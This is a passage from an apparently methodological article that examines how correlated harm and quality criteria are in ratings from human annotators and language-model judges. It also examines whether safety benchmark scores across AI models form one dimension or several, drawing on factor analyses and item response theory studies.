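| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

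People used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. They may have stopped after one tick because that was enough to move on, and survey respondents often settle for the first answer that seems good enough. When people went through the whole batch twice, once for each label, they marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive if that label came first and 54.4% if it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made the second round worse. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

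These differences carried over to models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a copy of BERT, a small language model, on each layout's labels and tested it on other tweets. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the other four. Those four models' predictions agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but with the one-screen model's predictions at only 0.68 to 0.75.

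The experiment measured how often people used the two labels but did not measure how strongly the labels correlated. These frequencies barely constrain the correlation, which could be anywhere from −0.62 to 0.59 given the one-screen percentages.

The layout of the rating task could change the number of dimensions found in the labels. Suppose, for example, that annotators consider 30 of 100 tweets both hateful and offensive, 30 only offensive, and 40 neither. If they answer two separate questions, the labels correlate at 0.53. If they see both boxes on one screen and tick only "hate speech" for 10 of the 30 tweets that deserve both, the correlation falls to 0.22. The effective number of dimensions rises from 1.6 to 1.9, although the annotators' opinions haven't changed. Halo could have the opposite effect on the same screen, if annotators who find a tweet nasty tick both boxes without thinking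 about each one.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same summaries

How much the criteria overlap can also depend on who does the rating. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) analyzed existing ratings of 1,600 computer-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Haldar and colleagues took each group's median scores and calculated how well the scores for each pair of criteria agreed.

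The crowd workers' scores for different criteria had an average alpha of 0.45, and all six pairs were between 0.36 and 0.57. The experts' average was only 0.05, but their alpha was 0.52 for coherence and relevance and 0.43 for consistency and fluency. The other four pairs were slightly negative. The experts seem to have distinguished two groups of criteria, whereas the crowd workers came close to repeating one overall score for all four criteria.

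Both groups rated the same summaries under the same instructions, so the summaries alone can't explain the crowd workers' overlap. The gap between 0.45 and 0.05 probably exaggerates the difference in correlation, though, because alpha also falls when one criterion gets higher scores than another. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of summaries, which lowers fluency's alpha with any criterion they scored more strictly. Similarly, one model judge's fluency scores had an alpha of −0.38 with the experts' scores but a rank correlation of 0.25, so it was much harsher than the experts but ordered the summaries somewhat similarly.

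### Residual halo in essay scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 model judges with human raters on student essays. The judges scored the main set, 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, on five competencies. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

Good writers tend to do well on several competencies, so the scores should correlate even without halo. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. If every pair had the average correlation, the effective number of dimensions would be between 1.4 and 2.6 out of 5. But we can't tell from this how much of the overlap comes from the judges.

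To separate the two, Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model like the one in the Berkeley hate speech project, with an essay's overall quality in place of a comment's hatefulness, and examined the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge's scores for grammar and argument tend to exceed the predictions on the same essays, the residuals for the two competencies correlate. Residual halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of competencies.

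The 12 judges had an average residual halo of 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli calculated the same statistic for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. It was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other, and 0.15 when pooled. The judges therefore seemed to show more halo than people, by slightly more than the preregistered threshold of 0.10.

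Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analyzed the people and models together:

| Essay set | Model judges: range | Model judges: median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge exceeded the more halo-prone human rater on either set, and the typical judge had less residual halo than either person.

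The first comparison was misleading because it used different essays, languages and scoring criteria for models and people. Criteria with overlapping definitions can leave correlated residuals even if raters have no halo. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found a related effect in verdicts on rubric criteria: after accounting for overall quality, the most similarly worded pairs of criteria were redundant 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more often than expected by chance. The first comparison also left out the human scores for the Brazilian essays, whose residual halo of 0.48 was higher than that of all but one of the judges. Those scores are a rough benchmark because they came from online correction platforms with no record of who gave them, but they are consistent with the second comparison.

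Residual halo also depends on which other raters are in the analysis. The human raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when they were analyzed on their own, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the same raters were analyzed with the models. This is probably because the statistical model estimates each essay's quality from the ratings themselves. Suppose raters score five traits, and half the variance in a rater's departures from an essay's true quality comes from an overall impression and half is specific to each trait. The rater's residuals on different traits should then correlate at 0.5. But if the essay's quality is estimated from only two such raters, each rater's impression shifts the estimate toward that rater's own scores, and the residuals correlate at only 0.29. With 13 raters, they correlate at 0.48.

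Sunkavalli considers the comparison between people and models unresolved, partly because the second analysis wasn't preregistered and came only after a reviewer criticized the first. The second analysis is still the better evidence. Neither analysis shows that 0.26 or 0.59 is the share of the raw correlation that halo creates, because residual halo is a correlation between what remains of the ratings after removing overall quality.

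### Judging criteria separately or together

In another follow-up, Sunkavalli had the six cheapest judges score each of the five competencies in a separate request instead of all at once. Median residual halo on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a drop. For these judges, scoring the competencies together seems to have created about half of the residual correlation. The test was exploratory, and separate requests could also lower the correlation by making each score noisier, so a lower correlation doesn't by itself mean better scores.

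People who evaluate computer-generated text have separated criteria for the same reason. In the competition described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), crowd workers rated naturalness and quality separately. When they rated naturalness, they didn't see the data the text was supposed to express, so they couldn't mark it down for factual errors. The paper cites earlier work to argue that this minimizes the correlation between the two ratings. A low correlation from such a procedure is partly a result of the design, so it isn't directly comparable to the correlation from a form that asks both questions at once.

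In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran a larger test of the same change on general rubrics, reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Three language models judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The texts included chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, learner essays and dialogues. Each model judged one criterion at a time and later judged each text's whole rubric in one request.

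Switching to the whole rubric changed 24% of the verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, 12% from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the same whole-rubric requests for about a tenth of the texts, 14%, 7% and 12% of the verdicts changed, respectively. On those texts, the share of verdicts that changed was 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points higher for switching methods than for repeating a request.

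Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement among three language-model judges and a classifier whose verdicts stayed fixed, on seven datasets with graded criteria. With whole rubrics, agreement rose on three datasets, fell on three and stayed the same on one. The largest changes were a fall from 0.70 to 0.62 on answers to general questions and a rise from 0.61 to 0.69 on one set of dialogues.

These figures measure agreement between judges on the same criterion, whereas halo concerns one judge's verdicts on different criteria. Two judges could agree because both distinguish the criteria well, or because both give every criterion the same verdict. The study therefore shows that judging criteria together changes verdicts, but not that it increases halo. The published verdicts should make it possible to test for increased halo by comparing the correlations between criteria under the two methods.

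Evidence on accuracy is mixed. Judging whole rubrics raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek, but without the learner essays no model clearly gained or lost accuracy. *RubricEval* (2026), which tested how well models check whether a response follows instructions, found separate judgments more accurate and suggests that a judge with a long checklist is more likely to overlook individual items. Separate judgments also cost more. Rao and Callison-Burch needed nearly five times as many requests for them but paid only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

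### The order of criteria

When a model scores a text on several criteria in one request, the order of the criteria can change the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, and rotated the criteria so that each appeared equally often in every position. The order had a statistically significant effect on the scores.

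This is not yet evidence about halo, because adding the same amount to every coherence score would leave the correlations unchanged. Order affects the correlations only if the shift varies from one text to the next, for example if a low first score pulls down the second.

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) comes closer to testing this. A language model writes its scores one after another, so each can depend on the scores already written. When the researchers moved coherence later in the list of criteria, GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores agreed less with those of experts. They interpret this as anchoring, in which earlier scores influence later ones. Anchoring would normally raise the correlation between criteria, but the lower agreement could also mean that later scores are noisier. The result is suggestive, and the model is now several generations old.

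Averaging over several random orders of the criteria would even out any advantage a criterion gets from its position, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the halo effect. If the first score influences the others in every order, the averages will contain that influence too.

### Applying the results to harm labels

Most of these experiments used essays, summaries or general rubrics rather than harm ratings. Kern and colleagues studied two kinds of harm, but in tweets rather than AI responses. The effect sizes may therefore not carry over to ratings of AI harm. A death threat could provoke a stronger overall reaction than a badly organized essay, which would increase halo. A concrete yes/no question, such as whether a response gives out an address, may produce little halo.

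Both people and models can label the same material differently depending on the form or grouping of the questions, so a difference between two safety datasets could come from their procedures. A difference between human annotators and model judges could also come from procedure if the people answer all the questions together and the models answer them one at a time.

With many criteria, even a moderate effect would substantially change the number of dimensions. If every pair of answers to the 16 DICES questions correlated at 0.31, and asking the questions separately reduced this to 0.16, as it did for Sunkavalli's residuals, the effective number of dimensions would rise from 6.6 to 11.6. These correlations come from essay scoring, so the example shows only how sensitive the count is.

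A halo experiment on safety labels could adapt the layouts that Kern and colleagues used. One randomly chosen group would answer every safety question about an AI response before moving on, and another would go through all the responses once for each question, in random order. Everyone in both groups would answer every question, so people's differing views of harm would affect both sets of correlations equally. Researchers would also need to repeat some questions to check that a lower correlation in the second group didn't just come from tired annotators making more random errors. Kern and colleagues have published their labels, so researchers can already run a first version of this comparison for hate speech and offensive language.

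## Scores given by language-model judges

Language models now give many of the scores that human annotators used to give. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria. Developers first used rubrics to evaluate models, and now also turn the scores into rewards during training. If a model judge can't tell two criteria apart, that error becomes part of the training signal. Chen and colleagues define the criteria in a rubric as "mutually independent units", but judges' scores on them are often not independent.

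### Five criteria on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard-Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. A judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same question. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had GPT-4o make this comparison separately for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They converted the verdicts to scores from 1 to 5 and ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments, keeping three factors:

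| Criterion | "Quality" | "Accuracy" | "Brevity" | Communality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 0.93 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.87 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The numbers in the three middle columns are loadings, the correlations between each criterion and each factor. A criterion's communality, the sum of its squared loadings, is the share of its variance that the three factors explain. The average communality is 64%.

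Correctness, completeness and style nearly form a single dimension. The loadings imply that their pairwise correlations are 0.81 to 0.90, and that all five criteria together have about 2.5 effective dimensions. Some of this overlap comes from the definitions, because under the judge's instructions correctness included following any request about style or formatting.

The choice of three factors is less well supported. The researchers kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 0.75, but random data routinely produce higher ones. A three-factor model of five criteria also has 12 loadings that can vary freely and only ten correlations to explain, so a good fit is hardly evidence for it.

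### Why safety stood apart

Safety had a communality of only 0.04, which could mean that it measured something almost entirely independent of the other criteria, as Feuer and colleagues concluded, or that safety scores hardly varied. They note that most models received nearly identical safety scores. Arena-Hard covers topics such as programming, mathematics and business operations, which give a model little opportunity to be unsafe, and the judge was instructed to declare a tie when in doubt.

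Suppose the judge declares a tie on safety in 96% of comparisons and, in the other 4%, chosen at random, gives safety the same score as quality. If the two answers are equally good on average, safety and quality correlate at √0.04 = 0.2 and share 4% of their variance. This matches the reported communality, even though the judge does not assess safety separately from quality. Repeating the analysis on prompts that invite harmful answers would help show whether safety is independent.

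The result also changes when each row is a model instead of a single judgment. Across models, safety scores correlated with overall scores at 0.73, averaged over four judges. Averaging each model's scores over hundreds of questions cancels much of the random error that would otherwise weaken the correlation. The models also varied widely in ability, which raises correlations. They ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model that probably does badly on almost everything.

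Another experiment in the same paper came close to measuring halo. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite one model's answers in a sarcastic tone without changing the factual claims, and the judge's overall score for that model fell by 96%. When they instead put one factual error into each answer, the score fell by only 13%. They report only overall scores for this experiment, so we can't tell whether sarcasm also made the judge rate accurate answers as less correct.

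### Factor collapse

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used the same benchmark and five criteria with four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. Averaged over the judges, Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. This correlation is 1 when two criteria put all the rows in the same order, even if the scores differ. Feuer and colleagues call these high correlations "factor collapse", meaning that the judges fail to distinguish criteria with different definitions.

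"Most pairs" must mean at least six of the ten, so the effective number of dimensions is at most 1.6. Safety, one of the five criteria, appears in only four pairs, so the statement could be true even if safety did not correlate with any other criterion. One judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, also skipped safety more often than any other criterion, giving no usable safety score in 33% of its judgments, with answers such as "N/A".

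The paper doesn't specify whether the rows are judgments or models. Models seem more likely, because the strongest correlation between criteria in the 2024 judgments was only about 0.90. If the rows are models, the collapse may only mean that better models give answers that are more correct, more complete and better written. The 12 models again ranged from OPT-125M to GPT-4, so large differences in ability could produce these correlations even with a careful judge.

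Feuer and colleagues also had models scored on correctness, conciseness and style in separate requests. The scores changed a lot, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. Scoring the criteria together therefore doesn't seem to explain why the rankings agree, although the researchers didn't test safety this way. Separate requests roughly halved residual halo in Sunkavalli's study, but that study compared essays, not models. The stable order is equally consistent with real differences between models and with judges confusing the criteria.

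The 2025 study also tested how well the five criteria predicted each judge's overall verdict. They explained 74% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% to 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without reasoning first. The unexplained variance could come from considerations outside the rubric, but some of it is probably noise. DeepSeek failed to give a usable verdict in at least 13% of these judgments, and the researchers recorded the failures as ties.

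After the verdicts were converted into one rating per model, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Five columns of random numbers would explain nearly half the variance among a dozen models, so this figure is less impressive than it looks. It also fits the correlations, where averages for whole models look much more one-dimensional than single judgments do.

### Seven harms in medical answers

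A study of medical answers found more separation between criteria. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had the model Ministral-14B answer 3,000 medical exam and research questions. Five models from different developers, including Ministral itself, then scored the 2,849 non-empty answers from 0 to 1 on seven harms:

- informational, such as factual errors
- social, such as stereotyping
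- psychological, such as causing anxiety
- autonomy, such as hiding options from the patient
- economic, such as recommending needless tests
- privacy
- epistemic, such as promoting pseudoscience

Each request to a judge covered only one harm, which should limit halo effects. The researchers took the median of the five judges' scores and calculated the correlations between harms separately for three sets of questions. The highest correlation was 0.68, between autonomy and economic harm, so they concluded that no pair was redundant.

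But seven criteria can have few dimensions even if no pair is redundant. If all 21 pairs correlated at 0.6, the effective number of dimensions would be 2.2. In the question set with the 0.68 correlation, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa single out four pairs, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.68. Since no other pair's correlation exceeds 0.68, the effective number must be between 1.9 and 5.1.

Some harms were also almost absent, as the share of answers with a median score above zero shows:

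| Question set | Informational | Social | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 90.5% | 25.1% | 1.6% |
| MedQA (clinical cases) | 78.3% | 22.2% | 1.1% |
| MedMCQA (entrance exams) | 58.7% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Only about 31 of the 2,849 answers had a privacy score above zero. If the scores were yes/no labels, privacy and informational harm could correlate at no more than 0.06 on MedMCQA. Graded scores can correlate somewhat more strongly, but the six pairs that include privacy would probably have low correlations regardless of how the judges treated privacy.

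A criterion that barely varies can add substantially to the effective number, because a correlation matrix gives every criterion the same weight regardless of how much it varies. If six harms all correlate with each other at 0.5, the effective number is 2.7. Adding a seventh harm that appears in only a handful of answers and correlates with none of the others raises it to 3.4.

Disagreement between the judges also lowers the correlations. The scores from any two judges correlated at 0.23 to 0.53, with an average of 0.43. By a standard formula, the average of five such scores has a reliability of about 0.79, and the median is probably about as reliable. A true correlation of 0.86 would then appear as 0.68. Halo effects could raise the correlations, since the same five judges scored every harm. No physician scored the answers, so even a precise count of dimensions would describe the judges'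 scores rather than human opinion.

### Criteria that react to safety or to model size

Researchers can learn more by changing the models in a known way and seeing which scores change. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues did this in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) using Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one model probes another in conversation and a judge scores the transcript on 38 criteria. They ran it on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, ten times for each setup.

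The test for safety compared a model of 9 billion parameters with a copy whose tendency to refuse requests had been removed. The test for size compared models of 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, both with their safety training intact. A criterion counted as reacting if its average score moved by at least half a point on the 1-to-10 scale and the difference was statistically significant.

| Result | Number of criteria |
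|---|---|
| Never appeared in a transcript | 13 |
| Appeared in fewer than 5% of transcripts | 8 |
| Appeared more often, but reacted to neither change | 3 |
| Reacted to safety only | 4 |
| Reacted to size only | 4 |
| Reacted to both | 6 |

Scores for cooperation with human misuse changed when refusals were removed, while scores for the realism of the scenario changed only with size. Scores on three criteria with very general names, "concerning", "disappointing" and "needs attention", changed most with safety and also changed with size. Two criteria whose scores respond differently to the same change can't be measuring exactly the same thing, even if they correlate strongly across transcripts.

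The division into groups depends partly on the cutoff. Scores on three criteria that clearly changed with safety also changed with size, and those changes were statistically significant but smaller than half a point. Not everything on the list is a harm, since an unrealistic scenario is a flaw in the test rather than in the model's behavior.

Gautam and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the same weighted combinations as the eigenvalue method, on the 14 criteria whose scores reacted. The first component accounted for 52.7% of the variance and the first four for 80%, which gives an effective number of dimensions of about 3. If the analysis included models without refusals, they would make scores on the safety-related criteria rise and fall together, so a set of ordinary models might give a higher number. The other 24 criteria aren't necessarily redundant, because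 the eight scenarios rarely or never produced the behavior that most of them measure.

### Correlated criteria and dispensable criteria

A criterion is dispensable if leaving it out would change no decision. Strongly correlated criteria often seem dispensable, but they may not be.

Suppose 95 of 1,000 responses involve both a privacy violation and cybercrime, five involve only a privacy violation, and five only cybercrime. The two labels correlate at 0.94, and the effective number of dimensions is 1.06. But a developer who drops the privacy label and blocks only cybercrime will release five responses that violate someone's privacy.

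*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) provides a real example, though its scores come from former management consultants instead of model judges. They scored 210 responses from three AI research agents, using a scale of 0 to 3 for each of five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution precision and format. The correlations between criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged 0.60.

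Asthana and colleagues infer that two or three factors underlie the five criteria, but they didn't run a factor analysis. Their correlations give an effective number of dimensions of 2.0. The largest eigenvalue is 3.4 and the second is about 0.7. Random data would give a second eigenvalue of roughly 1.1, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor. One expert gave all five scores for each response, so a halo effect may have contributed to that factor.

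The researchers accepted a response if it passed at least 80% of the yes/no checks for its task, had no score of 0, and averaged at least 2.5 across the five criteria. Of the 59 responses that passed enough checks, 12 scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, and all 12 were rejections:

| Only criterion below 2 | Responses |
|---|---|
| Execution precision | 5 |
| Data integrity | 4 |
| Format | 3 |
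| Analytical rigor | 0 |
| Relevance | 0 |

The paper counts all 12 as cases in which a single criterion was decisive, but 12 is an upper limit. Without the low score, a response would pass only if its other four scores averaged at least 2.5. Some of the 12 may not have met that threshold, since 13 other responses failed on their average despite having no score below 2.

The two criteria that correlated most strongly, execution precision and data integrity (0.74), were also the ones that most often blocked a response by themselves, accounting for nine of the 12 such cases. An analyst who dropped data integrity as redundant might have accepted up to four responses with unreliable facts or citations. Relevance correlated less strongly with both criteria, but it never blocked a response by itself. These counts are small, and a different acceptance rule could change which criteria are decisive.

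In No-Harm-Jury, privacy shows the opposite combination. It was only weakly correlated with social harm (0.10 to 0.39), but dropping it would change at most one verdict. The rule marks an answer as critical if the median score for any harm reaches 0.4, and privacy reached that threshold in just one of the 2,849 answers, probably because exam questions contain little private information. Privacy could matter much more for a medical assistant with access to patient records.

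### When judge scores can stand in for human ones

A developer who trains a model on judge scores needs to know how those scores correlate across criteria, whether or not people's scores would correlate in the same way. But if someone uses judge scores in place of human scores to count the dimensions in human judgments, the judge needs to reproduce the relations between criteria as well as the scores on each one.

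A model judge's scores can agree well with people's on each criterion and still contain fewer dimensions. Suppose people's scores for privacy violation and insult vary equally and are uncorrelated, and a model judge enters the average of the two for both criteria. The judge's scores correlate with people's at 0.71 on each criterion, which many researchers would consider good agreement. But the judge's scores for the two criteria are identical, so they contain one dimension instead of two. Researchers can detect this mistake by also correlating the judge's privacy scores with people's insult scores, because that correlation is 0.71 too, when it should be 0.

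The effective number of dimensions fell by almost half when language models imitated survey respondents. The choice of people also matters, since experts and crowd workers differed when they scored news summaries.

A fair test of a model judge would use responses in which every harm appears often enough to vary, including some that contain one harm without the others. People and model judges would answer the same questions in the same layout, with at least two independent scores from each group so that researchers can correct for random error. If the correlations between harm scores were closely matched in the two groups, researchers could reasonably use the judge to count dimensions in a larger collection of similar responses. None of the studies of Arena-Hard, medical answers or Petri compared judges with people in this way. A judge that passed the test on medical exam questions would need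 to be tested again before scoring conversations with patients, and a new version of the judge would also need its own test.

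## Safety test results compared across many models

An AI model that refuses to explain how to break into a house might still write hate mail. Across AI models, two harms correlate if the models that respond safely to one also tend to respond safely to the other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found at least two dimensions in safety scores, and possibly three, but Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that safety is "primarily unidimensional".

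### The two-parameter model

Both studies use a version of item response theory called the two-parameter model:

P(safe response) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is how safe the AI model generally is, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. For example, a model with θ = 1 has an 88% chance of responding safely to a question with b = 0 and a = 2, but only a 62% chance if a = 0.5. The Rasch model assumes that a is the same for every question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected this assumption on all eight of their benchmarks, using likelihood-ratio tests.

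If safety has one dimension, each AI model has a single θ that applies to every question, but it can still be safer on some topics than others. Suppose a privacy question has b = 2, a fraud question has b = −1, and both have a = 1. A model with θ = 1 responds safely 27% of the time on privacy and 88% on fraud, while a model with θ = 0 does so 12% and 73% of the time. Both models do much worse on privacy, but the first is safer on both topics. Real results can show a similar gap between topics. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that none of the six safest models responded safely to most questions about privacy and impersonation, although all six averaged above 83% overall. These low scores show that the topic is hard, but they don't show that it is a separate dimension.

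The statistical model also assumes that a higher θ always improves the chance of a good result. This assumption suits a test of arithmetic better than a test of caution, because an AI can refuse too much as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that evaluations lack a formal model for tendencies that have an ideal range.

Another difficulty is that many models score close to the maximum. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts in one benchmark. Models with safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% differed by nearly five units of θ, a gap that comes from 43 unsafe responses versus one. Correlations among such models can therefore depend on a few responses.

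### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, so each AI model got eight values of θ. The factor analysis used the 134 models with a valid score on every question.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The one-factor solution fitted badly, with a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of 0.32. A close fit conventionally requires an RMSEA below 0.06, which no solution reached. The comparative fit index, which should be above 0.95, was 0.88 for two factors and 0.97 for three. The percentages of variance explained imply at most about 3.5 effective dimensions out of 8.

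| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (truthful answers); Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) | Text-similarity model; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (harm in health contexts) | Matching of fixed phrases |

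Refusal strictness is a model's general readiness to refuse. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, at −0.67 to −0.77. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, though some balance the two better than others.

Averaging safety scores can hide opposite results. A model that refuses everything, for example, would get full marks on HarmBench and none on OR-Bench-Hard. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18, or 0.78 after reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores. The effective number of dimensions is about 1.3 either way, because it doesn't depend on the direction in which each test is scored.

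The truthfulness factor correlates at only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so how readily a model refuses barely predicts its score on that factor. But two individual benchmarks, TruthfulQA and AHB, correlate at −0.56, meaning that models with safer responses on AHB tended to give less truthful answers on TruthfulQA.

Contextual harm is less distinct, since it correlates at 0.65 with strictness. It also rests on only two benchmarks, which correlate at 0.58. Truthfulness rests on only two as well, which correlate at 0.52. This is a weakness in both because a factor with only two benchmarks describes little more than one correlation that the other factors don't explain.

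Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also analyzed the individual questions without first reducing each benchmark to one score. A criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored two dimensions. Predictions for models left out of the fit improved sharply with a second dimension, about half as much with a third, and only slightly with a fourth. The researchers treat two dimensions as the firm result but say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. They also describe the factor names as summaries rather than validated concepts.

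### Eighteen harm categories and one dominant dimension

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model configurations, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words. Each configuration answered 315 harmful requests ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million responses. The requests came from 18 categories, such as theft, self-harm and hate speech. GPT-5.2 scored the responses on a scale that the researchers then reduced to safe or unsafe.

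The first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 that the researchers required before treating safety as one dimension. They also report high correlations between the harm categories. After the model accounted for each configuration's overall safety, the remaining variation showed almost no grouping by category. Responses to two requests from the same category had an average residual correlation of 0.03, compared with 0.004 for requests from different categories.

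A large ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second means that one dimension dominates, but the others can still matter. If all 18 categories correlated at only 0.26, the ratio would be 7.4, yet the effective number of dimensions would be 8.3. The actual correlations are high, so the real effective number is probably much lower. But the configurations agreed only moderately on which categories were hardest, scoring 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since failures were rare in most categories, and some may come from smaller dimensions.

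On a second dataset, with 14 harm categories and 53 configurations, the ratio was 3.3, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. The second set of requests may cover more varied behavior, or the result may be due to noise, because each configuration answered each request only once. In their simulation of data with a single factor, the first component accounted for 24% of the variance with one response per request and 73% with ten. Repeating the second test with ten responses per request would help separate the two explanations.

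### Different topics and different behaviors

The studies disagree mostly because they tested different behaviors. Zhang and colleagues varied the topic of the request, but the right response was nearly always to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested whether models answered harmless requests and whether they answered truthfully. A single tendency to refuse can cover requests about theft, drugs and harassment, but it doesn't help a model identify popular beliefs that are false.

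The two sets of results agree where they overlap. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain different harmful requests, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.89, as one would expect if refusal works much the same way across topics. A version of the Fonseca Rivera study limited to those two benchmarks and AHB would probably have found one factor. Truthfulness is the clearest additional factor, while adding harmless requests wouldn't necessarily create one, since over-refusal is mostly the opposite end of strictness.

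Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, also found a strong negative relationship between refusal and over-refusal, using 53 AI models and 56 benchmarks. They fitted one statistical model with a shared θ for each pair of benchmarks and another with a separate θ for each benchmark. Among pairs of concepts, separate values improved predictions most for refusal and over-refusal. But a shared θ cannot represent two tests whose scores move in opposite directions, so this result doesn't show whether refusal and over-refusal are two dimensions or two ends of one.

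A single safety score is also less dependable when it combines different behaviors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzes results from four benchmarks, including one on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). About 59% of the random variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The estimated reliability of a combined score was 0.25, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be nearly useless or very reliable.

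The explanation based on behavior does not account for why AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer don't belong with refusal strictness, even though both test whether models refuse harmful requests.

### Differences between judges

The scoring methods could explain where those two benchmarks ended up. The three factors match the methods in the table above exactly: language-model judges for strictness, phrase matching for contextual harm, and other automated scorers for truthfulness. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used each benchmark's prescribed scorer, so their design can't separate what a benchmark tests from how it is scored.

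Phrase matching is particularly vulnerable to changes in style. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models apologized in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 but in 0–4% by early 2026. A scorer that looks for apologies may miss a newer model's refusals. AdvBench and Health-ORSC could then correlate partly because both depend on how a model phrases a refusal. The lists of phrases may be broad enough to avoid this, but rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would be a better test.

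Desai and colleagues found that how a benchmark is scored can matter more to its model rankings than the concept it tests. When they divided benchmarks by whether they used a language-model judge, sharing a method strongly predicted similar rankings, but sharing a concept such as refusal or reasoning didn't. When they divided the benchmarks more finely, into three formats, format and concept both mattered, but format had about twice the effect.

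Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 models on the prompts from five benchmarks and scored every set of responses with all five benchmarks' scorers. For one set of prompts, the scorers marked anywhere from 12% to 97% of the same responses unsafe. Changing the scorer generally changed unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did, though the researchers call this suggestive because they tested so few models.

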